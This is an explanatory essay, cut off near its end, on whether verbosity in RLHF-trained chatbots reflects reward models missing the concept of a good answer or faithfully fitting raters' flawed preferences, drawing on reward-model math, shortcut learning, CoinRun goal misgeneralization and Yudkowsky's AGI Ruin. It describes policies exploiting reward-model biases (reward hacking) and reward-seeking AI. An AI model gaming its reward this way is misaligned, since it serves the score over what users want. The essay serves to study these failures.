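# Whether length bias in AI models shows a failure to learn human values or an accurate fit to flawed ratings

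## How human ratings become a reward, and where length comes in

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the added content doesn't justify the length. It is common in chatbots, which run on large language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and their makers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its post said the model was "often excessively verbose" and named two causes. One was bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The other was over-optimisation, which means training a model to raise a measured score so far that its true quality stops improving or gets worse. For the second cause, the post cited two earlier papers, including *Learning to summarize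 from human feedback* (2020), which had used much the same training method for summaries of Reddit posts.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised as recently as September 2026, treats which training errors produce failures of this kind as an open question. Models also remain verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. When asked "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, replied with the one word Jupiter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all named Jupiter and added its diameter in miles and kilometres, and DeepSeek's answer ran to four bullet points and a closing line about "the undisputed king of the planets". The additions were true, but the prompt had not asked for them. Across the models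 with known release dates, newer ones were if anything slightly wordier, so greater ability does not seem to reduce verbosity.

### From a pair of answers to a trained chatbot

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the planet question. The concise one is "Jupiter". The padded one is "Jupiter" followed by forty words on its size and mass. The rater picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. (The rater can also be another AI model; the label looks the same.)

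A preference label contains little information. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the other one shown. Some companies ask raters how strongly they prefer it, but developers commonly reduce their responses to a simple choice before training. The label also omits the reason for the choice, so a rater who wanted the diameter produces the same label as one who skimmed both answers and mistook length for thoroughness.

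*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT. ChatGPT was later trained by the same method with small changes. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The comparison data covered some 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels often conflict, and the next step needs a formula that can handle conflicting labels.

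The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of noisy choice. Every answer has an underlying score, r. When a rater compares two answers, each score gets a random nudge, and the rater picks whichever total comes out higher. If the nudges are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), then

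P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability P that a rater chooses one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap equals the log odds of the choice, ln(P / (1 − P)), so if 60% of raters choose the padded answer about Jupiter, its score must be about 0.4 higher than the concise answer's.

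The random nudges account for isolated mistakes, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, which average out over many labels. But a habit that most raters share remains however many labels are collected. If raters are generally a little too impressed by length, the formula has no separate term for that bias, so it goes into r along with everything else they like.

In practice, engineers train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. For each label, the training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. If a rater chose the padded answer, the loss is 0.31 when the reward model scored it 1 point above the concise answer and 1.31 when it scored it 1 point below. With enough raters on that single pair,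 the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.4, where the model reproduces the 60–40 split.

Real datasets rarely have that many labels on one pair, so the reward model has to generalize from other prompts and answers, and it can make errors that the raters did not. Its overall accuracy is a weak check for such errors. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings were in the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. These figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. A model could still reach them while giving length too much weight, as long as length usually predicted the raters' choices.

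The last stage trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score were all that counted, the policy could wander off into strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore charge it for drifting from the model it started as:

reward used in training = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

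Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, and Lambert reports that most implementations still did in 2026. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

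Zeng and colleagues give a closed-form solution to this problem. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets β at 0.04. With that value, if the two Jupiter answers started out equally likely, a score gap of 0.4 would make the padded one e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the concise one. Training runs do not normally reach this optimum, but a 60–40 lean among raters can still become something close to a fixed rule in the chatbot, before counting any lengthening from the training algorithm itself.

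Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation, the term OpenAI used, from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy still earns high scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Over-optimisation therefore requires some error in the score. OpenAI's two causes could both apply, since the trainers' taste could introduce an error and heavy optimisation could magnify it. OpenAI did not say in its post whether the reward model had also added an error of its own.

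### Having a concept and being aimed at it

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and adding a small new part on top. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* explains that they start with a language model because a reward model needs to understand language. The language model condenses the text being scored into a long list of numbers, h, called an embedding. The new part multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the reward, r = w · h. The weights w start out random. According to Lambert, this design is still the most common.

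Before the network is trained on any preference labels, the list h may already contain all the information the network will need, including that the answer about Jupiter is correct, covers what the user asked, and is forty words longer than necessary. The score is still arbitrary because the weights are, so the reward does not yet depend on this information in any useful way. Training then adjusts the weights, and usually the layers beneath them too, until the scores fit the labels.

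People easily confuse two questions about a trained network. The first is whether it contains a value concept, an internal representation of what the designers want, which here means a good or helpful answer. The second is whether its reward depends on that concept. Training that creates this dependence is called concept attachment. A doctor may know which treatment suits a patient and still work under a contract that pays by the procedure. Likewise, a reward model could represent helpfulness well and still base much of its score on word count. The policy might also represent that one word would be enough and still write four bullet points, because training made bullet points more likely.

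Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has such a concept in a form that training could use. The design of the reward model shows only that a network can have the concept without the reward being based on it.

### Three length weights

Writers on length bias often shift between blaming the raters and blaming the reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) first describe a reward model that finds shortcuts, "misleadingly assuming that humans prefer longer responses". They later say that raters may prefer longer text and call this expected. If raters do prefer it, the assumption is not misleading, at least as a prediction of what they choose. Both statements can be partly true only if the reward model favors length more than the raters do.

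We can write an answer's score as q + w · L, where L is its length in tens of words, q covers everything else about it, and w, the length weight, is how much ten more words add to the score when everything else stays fixed. We need to distinguish three such weights.

- **b\*** is what extra length is worth to people on full reflection.
- **b** is the weight raters actually give it when they produce preference labels.
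- **g** is the weight the reward model gives it.

The total bias in the reward is the distance from the first to the last, and it splits in two:

g − b\* = (b − b\*) + (g − b)

The first bracket is label error, the difference between what raters choose and what they would endorse. The second is fitting error, the difference between raters' choices and the network's approximation of those choices. This decomposition is meant for this discussion and does not come from a published paper. The algebra is trivial, since it only adds and subtracts b.

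Some invented figures for the Jupiter pair show why separating the two errors is useful. The padded answer has forty extra words, or four units of length. Suppose for the moment that the padding matters only as length, and that 60% of raters choose the padded answer, so b is 0.1. The reward model slightly exaggerates this preference, with g at 0.15, and predicts that 65% will choose it. Suppose also that on reflection people would slightly prefer to be spared the forty words, so b\* is −0.05. The total bias is then 0.20, of which 0.15 is label error and 0.05 is fitting error. If the raters were instead indifferent to padding, with g and b\* unchanged, b would be 0. The total would still be 0.20, but the label error would fall to 0.05 and the fitting error would rise to 0.15. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so is the chatbot trained on it, so nobody could tell the cases apart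 by looking at the chatbot's long answers. The two errors can also have opposite signs. A reward model that gave length less weight than its raters did would offset part of their error.

Of the three weights, g is the easiest to measure, because anyone with access to the reward model can have it score two versions of an answer. Measuring b requires people to judge pairs of answers that differ in length and as little else as possible. Ordinary preference labels are a poor substitute because they mix the effect of length with that of quality. In Zeng and colleagues' example of preference data, a student asks how to answer a professor about a late assignment. The preferred reply drafts a courteous email, while the rejected one says that professors have to deal with it. The preferred reply is more than twice as long, but its length is hardly what makes it better.

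The weight b\* is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a record of what raters would choose on full reflection. It need not be zero. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise, since a longer answer may tell the reader more. The weight surely varies with the question, so a single figure is at best an average. It also depends on whose reflection counts. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and that a contractor may misjudge what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. They asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Comparing b\* with b also assumes that the reflective judge is about as noisy as the hurried one, since in the Bradley-Terry model a more consistent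 judge has larger weights on everything.

The closest thing to a direct estimate of b\* comes from Borisov and colleagues, who wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of their prompts, meaning the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. On such prompts, any further words can reasonably be valued at about zero, or slightly less because they take time to read. But Borisov and colleagues chose questions with short answers, and they rewrote or dropped any prompt on which their reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. They concede that no universal standard for the length of a reply exists. There is no agreed length for the email to the professor, for instance, though one word is enough to name the largest planet.

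## The view that the reward missed the concept of a good answer

Suppose that much of the total bias is fitting error. The raters' taste for long answers would then be only part of the explanation, and the rest would lie in how training turns labels into a reward. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. A pretrained language model already represents the difference between padding and substance.
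2. Preference labels mostly follow substance.
3. The reward comes to depend on length anyway.
4. So training tied the reward to length because length was the cheaper feature to use.

On this view, the network had a concept of a good answer, but training failed to attach the reward to it. No single author makes the whole argument about length. The evidence that networks represent quality comes from studies of the internals of reward models, while the claim that networks favor features that are easy to learn rests mostly on experiments with images and toy tasks. Writers on the subject tend to assume that the ratings reflect the substance of the answers.

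### What the network represents

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for length inside five reward models. They had a language model write correct answers to school maths questions, about 171 words long on average, and then pad them to about 477. Averaging the embeddings of the padded answers and subtracting the average for the concise ones gave them a direction, p, that marks verbosity. They could then delete that direction from any embedding h before the reward model computed its score:

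h_new = h − (p · h) p

This did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and it narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers. If the scores had depended on length alone, the change would have ruined them. The embedding therefore held information about quality as well as length, and a simple operation could separate the two. But these models had already been trained on preference labels, which may have helped to put the information about quality there. Their scores must also have depended on quality to a fair degree, so training can partly succeed in attaching the reward to the concept of a good answer.

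Evidence from a language model not trained as a reward model is weaker. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) fitted a linear probe, a small classifier similar in form to a reward model's scoring layer, to such a model's internal states. The probe picked the reply that people preferred in about 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% for a more elaborate classifier, but this fell to about 65% once Kirin added proper controls. Raters disagree, so even a good probe would not reach 100%, and predicting which reply a rater prefers is not the same as telling substance from padding. Still, 61% falls far short of showing that the model already had a concept of a good answer for training to find.

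Sometimes a model seems to lack the concept altogether. The oldest design among Fein and colleagues' five models, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling correct maths answers from incorrect ones of similar length. It usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. The model had no usable knowledge of correctness, so its length bias was not a failure to attach the reward to that knowledge.

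### Whether the labels follow substance

A shortcut is an easily detected feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label was meant to measure. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and confident phrasing as common shortcuts in reward models, and contrasts them with genuine quality. Calling length a shortcut assumes that the labels were about quality and that length merely correlated with it.

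This assumption is plausible for many pairs, such as the two replies about the late assignment, but the people who describe length as a shortcut don't hold it consistently. Shen and colleagues also expect annotators to favour longer text. Singhal and colleagues blame reward models more than any other part of the training process, but also describe them as easily influenced by length biases in the preference data.

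Their evidence that reward depends on length is much stronger. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models. Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 answers with a standard reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. Neither result shows that reward depended on length more than the labels did, and this is the weakest point in the argument.

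### Why length is cheap

Researchers knew about shortcuts from image recognition before chatbots were common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. Most photographs of cows show them on grassland, so the networks could usually succeed by detecting grass. The paper also notes that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Reward models are trained with the same kind of loss.

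A reward model could rely on length as those networks relied on grass. Measuring length takes little more than counting, whereas checking an answer takes different knowledge for every prompt. Every answer has a length, so the model can learn something about length from almost every label, while knowing Jupiter's diameter helps it predict very few. Because better answers are often longer, rewarding length lowers the loss from the start. Shen and colleagues based a remedy on this idea. They trained a small network alongside the main reward model, using a higher learning rate and text blurred with random noise. They expected the small network to absorb the length pattern, and they discarded it after training.

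The arithmetic of training shows how a cheap feature can get ahead. Take the simplest reward model, r = w · h, with the embedding h frozen. Each label moves the weight on a feature by an amount proportional to

(1 − P) · d

where P is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and d is how far the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on that feature. Imagine that h has one number for quality, on which two answers differ by 1, and one for length, on which they differ by 4. The better answer wins 90% of labels and the longer one wins 60%. At the start P is 0.5, so the average push on the quality weight is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.4. The push on the length weight is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 4, which is also 0.4. The weights are now equal, but the length numbers are four times as big, so the model scores the longer answer higher whenever length and quality disagree. It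 does so even though quality was much the better guide.

More training removes this particular error. If the two features' errors are independent, the best fit gives a difference in quality about 2.2 points and a difference in length about 0.4, and a linear model will reach that fit in enough steps. So far, then, length has only an early advantage from being easier to learn.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that in deeper networks the distortion can remain after training. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it less well but made up more of the input signal. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier, and called the excess shortcut bias, which corresponds to g − b here. Linear models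 had little of it, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it worse. In a test with pictures, a standard image network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a smaller square, even when the square was the better predictor. The result for linear models doesn't apply to most reward models, because engineers usually retrain the layers beneath the scoring weights.

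Wang, Tian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They note that people want many things from an answer, such as truth, relevance and a suitable tone, and that a reward model has to compress them all into one score. They call the traits that survive this compression "survivor features". Length is one because it correlates with quality and is easier to express in a single score than conciseness, which depends on what the prompt needed. The reward model therefore gives length too much weight, and the policy exploits this. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that a single score leaves out preference information the reward model holds internally.

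Compression into one number can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and colleagues themselves write the true objective as a single number, and a perfect judge could also give each answer one score. The network's number must be bad for some other reason, such as limited capacity (which they mention), too few labels, or the kind of distortion that Hermann and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and they allow that raters may favour length themselves, in which case part of the weight on length would come straight from the labels.

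### Cheaper than what?

The claim that training favoured the feature that was easier to learn explains length bias only if the harder one would have fitted the labels at least as well. In the invented figures for Jupiter, 60% of raters chose the padded answer, although on reflection people would slightly prefer the concise one. A reward that followed the reflective preference would give the padded answer a 45% chance of winning and have an average loss of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a reward that matched the raters. Training lowers the loss, so it would move the reward towards the raters' pattern however easy the value concept was to learn.

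Some shortcuts do meet the condition. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in two corners and the moons in the other two. Shape and location fitted the training pictures equally well, and the network learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut. The cause was inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In Hermann and colleagues' datasets, the feature that was harder to learn would have fitted better, but the networks still relied too much on the shortcut.

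Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different rewards explain the same set of preference labels, and that collecting more labels doesn't single one out. Inductive bias could therefore decide between them, but the same ambiguity makes it hard to establish from the labels alone that quality would have fitted them as well as length.

Pretraining complicates the comparison too. Hermann and colleagues trained their small networks from scratch, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes learning to extract a feature from learning to prefer it. Its experiments with the language model RoBERTa suggest that pretraining can teach both, though the preference takes far more data. Today's models are trained on far more data than RoBERTa was, so they may favour substance over length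 more than the experiments with small networks imply.

Even without failed attachment, g can exceed b. A network that judges correctness unreliably benefits from using length as a clue, as an optimal classifier would, and the DeBERTa model may have been doing this. Evidence for failed attachment therefore has to come from networks that can judge quality but in which length still overrides that judgment.

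Fein and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction. Several newer reward models penalised verbosity so heavily that they scored some concise wrong answers above padded correct ones. These models could pick out correct answers of ordinary length, and it is hard to believe that people would prefer a wrong answer just because it was shorter. So length seems to have outweighed correctness, even though the models could detect it. However, the models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the reversal may reflect how that curation changed the labels.

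Lamparth and colleagues tried removing the incentive for length directly. They trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model, subtracting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They conclude that the pressure had moved to another surface feature, as one would expect if the reward depended on a set of such features. A simpler explanation may be that hedging takes words, so penalizing length encourages the policy to stop hedging.

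### Reward models have no goals

Even if a reward model clearly missed the concept of a good answer, that might be only weak evidence about an AI's goals. A reward model scores text and doesn't pursue anything. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward updates the policy, making some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation, and doesn't define the policy's goal. If a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin, the AI is likely to acquire trash-related habits, but has no particular reason to start wanting button presses. By the same reasoning, a chatbot trained on a length-biased reward could habitually add bullet points without valuing length.

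This is a good reason not to infer a policy's goals from its reward model. But the attachment problem then arises in the policy, because its habits still have to depend on some feature of the situation, which may be the wrong one. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, using GPT-2, a small early language model. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the reward favoured positive text if the rating was above six and negative text otherwise. During training, the word "review" preceded the high ratings, so the policy could respond to the word and ignore the number.

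Across several such tasks, policies relied more on the intended feature when it was easier to detect than the accidental one. When the intended feature was harder to detect, they needed more counterexamples, which are training prompts where the accidental feature appears alone. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, policies needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples to earn high reward on such prompts. The reward always followed the intended feature, so the mistakes arose in the policy. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and each task had only one accidental feature, but these results are more direct evidence about goals than a reward model's scores are.

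In a footnote to the essay, Turner makes the more hopeful point that training can more easily build on concepts a network already has. Training might therefore build on a policy's good concept of helpfulness, but the policy also has a concept of length, and the footnote doesn't settle which is easier to build on. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also treats policies that do pursue reward as a plausible danger. In such a policy, an error in the reward would be an error in the policy's goal.

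### What should happen if the view is right

The view predicts that g is greater than b, because training adds to whatever weight the raters gave to length. It also predicts that some bias will persist under clean labels, where raters choose as they would on full reflection, as long as longer answers tend to be better in the training data. A dataset in which short answers win as often as long ones removes both the shortcut and the rater error, and Cruz and colleagues' policies relied less on the accidental feature after training on enough counterexamples. If length bias disappeared after training on such a dataset, either explanation could still be correct.

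## The view that the network correctly fitted flawed labels

The opposite explanation is that most of the total bias is label error. On this view, raters choose longer answers more often than they would on full reflection, the reward model learns how often they do so, and the policy writes what the reward model scores highly. This would be faithful fitting, in which the learned reward reproduces the pattern in the labels, including the raters' mistakes, without adding to it. Long answers would then be evidence about the data, but poor evidence about whether a network can learn what people value.

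### Why the best fit includes length

Take the Jupiter pair again, with 60% of raters choosing the padded answer, which is four units of ten words longer. Averaged over many labels, training moves the length weight by an amount proportional to

(share who chose the longer answer − share the model predicted) × extra length

A reward model that ignored length would predict 50%, so the push would be (0.60 − 0.50) × 4 = 0.4 and the weight would rise. At a weight of 0.1, the model predicts 60% and the push is zero. At 0.15, it predicts 65% and the push is −0.2, which lowers the weight. Training therefore corrects a length weight that is too large as well as one that is missing, and the weight settles where g equals b.

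The network needs enough labels to rule out an exaggerated weight on length. If 600 of 1,000 raters chose the padded answer, that result would be nearly 90 times as probable under a weight of 0.1 as under 0.15, and more than 500 million times as probable as under a weight of 0. If 60 of 100 raters chose it, the result would be only about 1.6 times as probable under 0.1 as under 0.15, and the network could easily learn a moderately exaggerated weight.

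This arithmetic holds whatever the reason raters prefer length. Networks can cope with a good deal of random mislabelling, but systematic rater error is a predictable gap between what raters choose and what they would endorse on full reflection. It therefore helps to predict the labels, just as accuracy does. In the invented figures b is 0.1 and b\* is −0.05, so a reward model that fitted these raters perfectly would still have a total bias of 0.15, all of it label error. Using a larger network would only bring the bias closer to 0.15.

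### Tracing the bias to raters

OpenAI partly took this view when it blamed ChatGPT's verbosity on its trainers' preference for long answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, express it in a causal diagram. With ideal raters, length could affect a label only by making the answer better or worse. Their diagram adds a direct arrow from length to the label because human labels are often biased. They point out that more data or a bigger model reduces errors caused by too little data or too small a model, but neither removes bias in the labels.

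Their remedy sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. If their diagram is right, a model trained this way should predict the raters' choices slightly worse, because it has given up something that predicted them. The penalty may also discard useful information, since longer answers are sometimes better and it discourages the model from scoring them higher on average.

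Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for biases of this sort in 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection of preference data. When only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then tested reward models trained on that collection with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The models scored the list version higher about as often as people preferred it, and their rankings differed from the majority of raters' choices on only 12.6% of pairs. It therefore looks plausible that the models accurately fitted the ratings for formatting, but jargon is harder for this view to explain. Annotators had chosen the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the models' rankings differed from people's choices on more than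 half of the jargon pairs.

Even the match on lists is less exact than it appears, because the comparison counts how often the list version got the higher score, regardless of the margin. A reward model could give lists twice the weight that people do and still score the list version higher as often as people prefer it.

Zack M. Davis defends a broader version of this position through Simplicia, a character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, who argues about AI risk with a pessimist named Doomimir. Simplicia accepts that developers may "train the wrong thing", but thinks one can usually see, at least in retrospect, how training encouraged the bad behaviour. One of her examples is the preachy tone she dislikes in Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had a language model label answers according to a written list of principles, and she isn't surprised that a model trained to conform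 to a committee's principles sounds preachy. She doesn't discuss length, but a chatbot that became wordy because its trainers liked long answers would suit her argument. Her other main example, a video game, is less similar to length bias than it first appears.

### CoinRun and the difference between a wrong signal and a wrong generalisation

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

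The reward was correct in every training level. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same points, so the reward didn't favor either, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, which is the fix Simplicia has in mind.

Changing the learning algorithm can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent reached the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small gain may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. An agent with a different algorithm went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. It had trained on the same kind of levels and kept learning during the test, but received no reward information while doing so. The algorithm's inductive bias therefore mattered as well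 as the data.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses cases like this to separate two ways a system can end up with an unwanted goal. Either the feedback was incorrect, or it was correct but compatible with several goals and the network learned the wrong one. The paper distinguishes three objectives: what the designers want, what they train on, and what the system's behaviour reveals. For a reward model's treatment of length, these correspond to b\*, b and g. Incorrect feedback is label error, a gap between b\* and b, while learning the wrong goal is fitting error, a gap between b and g.

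Whether length bias is a failure to learn or an accurate fit to flawed labels depends on which network is being discussed. If a reward model exaggerates its raters' preference for long answers, the reward model has generalised wrongly. But the policy trains on the reward model's scores, so for the policy the same exaggeration is an error in the training signal. Much of the disagreement over whether length bias is "in the data" may come from people looking at different stages of training.

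Length bias in a reward model would be like CoinRun if the raters had always judged correctly and longer answers had merely tended to be better. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small tasks of this type. In some, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in examples where the agent goes straight to the goal, calm water predicts success. A network that learns a reward from comparisons of such examples can end up rewarding calm water anywhere. This happened in some training runs but not in others that used different random seeds, which suggests that the labels were consistent with either reward. Chen and colleagues improved the results on most tasks by choosing more informative comparisons, without correcting any labels.

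On the faithful-fitting view, length bias resembles a hypothetical version of CoinRun in which a human referee awards the points and is so impressed by fast running that agents often get points for running past the coin. An agent that ran right would then have learned what earned points. Moving the coin around would not help, because the same referee would make the same mistake in the new levels. Likewise, having raters who overvalue length judge more varied answers would produce more labels with the same bias. Simplicia's phrase "train the wrong thing" covers both versions of the game, but the original needs more varied levels and the hypothetical one needs a better referee.

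The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by their main cause, either incorrect training rewards or inductive bias. This allows for a mixture of causes, which seems right for length bias. But it requires knowing what the training signal was, which can be hard to establish. Shah and colleagues discuss a case where InstructGPT gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried the habit over to a harmful one. But the contractors rating its answers were putting helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that contractors had been split on such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

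The reward in CoinRun is a few lines of code, so anyone can work out what the agent would have received in a level it never saw. When the reward comes from human raters, someone has to ask them how they would rate a new response.

### When "the labels were flawed" is only an excuse

Preference labels omit the raters' reasons, so after any failure someone can suppose that raters must have rewarded it. In a related complaint, Doomimir says Simplicia can explain the coin afterwards but questions whether she could have named that specific failure in advance. He argues that with very powerful systems, developers will have to make such predictions.

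This demand is fair for length, and people could meet it by measuring b and b\* before looking at the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method is a reasonable way to estimate b. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, so any quirks of machine rewriting should appear in both. For most features they hired raters online, collected three judgements for each of 100 pairs and took the majority view.

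However, those raters also had to justify each choice in writing. A rater who has to explain why forty extra words about Jupiter made an answer better may notice that they didn't. The resulting estimate could fall between b and b\*, which would make the original labels look less biased than they were. It would be best to ask the original raters, working under the original conditions.

A preference for longer answers is not necessarily an error. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 as the rater and found that it preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. But when they repeated an answer three times, which made it longer without adding information, GPT-4 chose the original more often than the repeated version. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also did badly. GPT-4 seems to have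 preferred longer answers largely because they usually contain more information. Repetition also makes an answer look broken, so GPT-4 might still favor padding that reads more smoothly, and human raters may behave differently. Still, counting GPT-4's whole preference for longer answers as label error would overestimate the error.

### Answers the raters never saw

A reward model could fit its labels well on average and still be badly wrong about unusual answers. Suppose that raters compared answers about Jupiter of up to 100 words, and that a weight of 0.1 for every ten words described their choices perfectly. If the reward model applies the same weight to an answer with 400 extra words, it gives that answer 4 more points than the single word "Jupiter" and predicts that 98% of raters would choose it, though surely most would not. No label contradicts the prediction, and the policy earns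 a higher score by writing such answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result about reward models altered to remove a bias. A tester cannot use any score computed on a fixed set of test answers to distinguish a real repair from a change that moved the bias elsewhere or made the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward for every answer. The policy trained on the altered model writes different answers, and the damage may appear only in those. Correct rankings aren't enough either, because the sizes of the scores also affect the policy. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, the drift penalty.

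If the data are still at fault because nobody labelled any 400-word answers, the fault is missing labels, not incorrect ones, which makes the case much more like CoinRun. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, calls over-optimisation a problem of measurement, not generalisation. That is true of the policy, but the reward model in this example has failed to generalise. So the claim that g equals b is believable only for answers similar to the ones that people rated.

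### Predictions

Within that range, the view predicts that g equals b. If careful measurements showed g well above b, the reward model would have added its own bias, however flawed the labels were. Retraining on the same labels with a different random seed should also give nearly the same length weight, unlike in Chen and colleagues' tasks.

If this view is right, the direction of the bias should follow the dataset, so raters who dislike padding should produce a reward model that penalises it. Among the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the oldest design rewarded verbosity and several newer models penalised it. This doesn't by itself show that the data caused the difference. Even if the data did cause it, a network relying on length as a shortcut would also learn the direction of its bias from the data.

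A sharper test would correct the labels by replacing each choice with the one that raters would make on full reflection, while keeping the same pairs, including all those in which the longer answer is better. If the network fits its labels faithfully, g for the Jupiter pair should fall to −0.05, the value of b\*, and the total bias should vanish. If training favours length because it is easy to learn, some of the bias should remain.

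## The view that fitting the raters correctly is itself the failure

On the faithful-fitting view, a reward model inheriting its raters' mistakes is fairly good news, because better ratings should then fix the chatbot. Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same premise and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that an AI far smarter than people would kill them, and point 20 concerns human raters.

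### Better prediction means learning the mistakes

Yudkowsky argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A network that faithfully learns their ratings therefore learns an inaccurate description of what people want. He calls this a fact about the environment, so a better learner wouldn't avoid it. The ratings contain the errors, and the best explanation of the ratings has to include them. That explanation will be partly a psychological theory of when people give high scores to things that don't deserve them.

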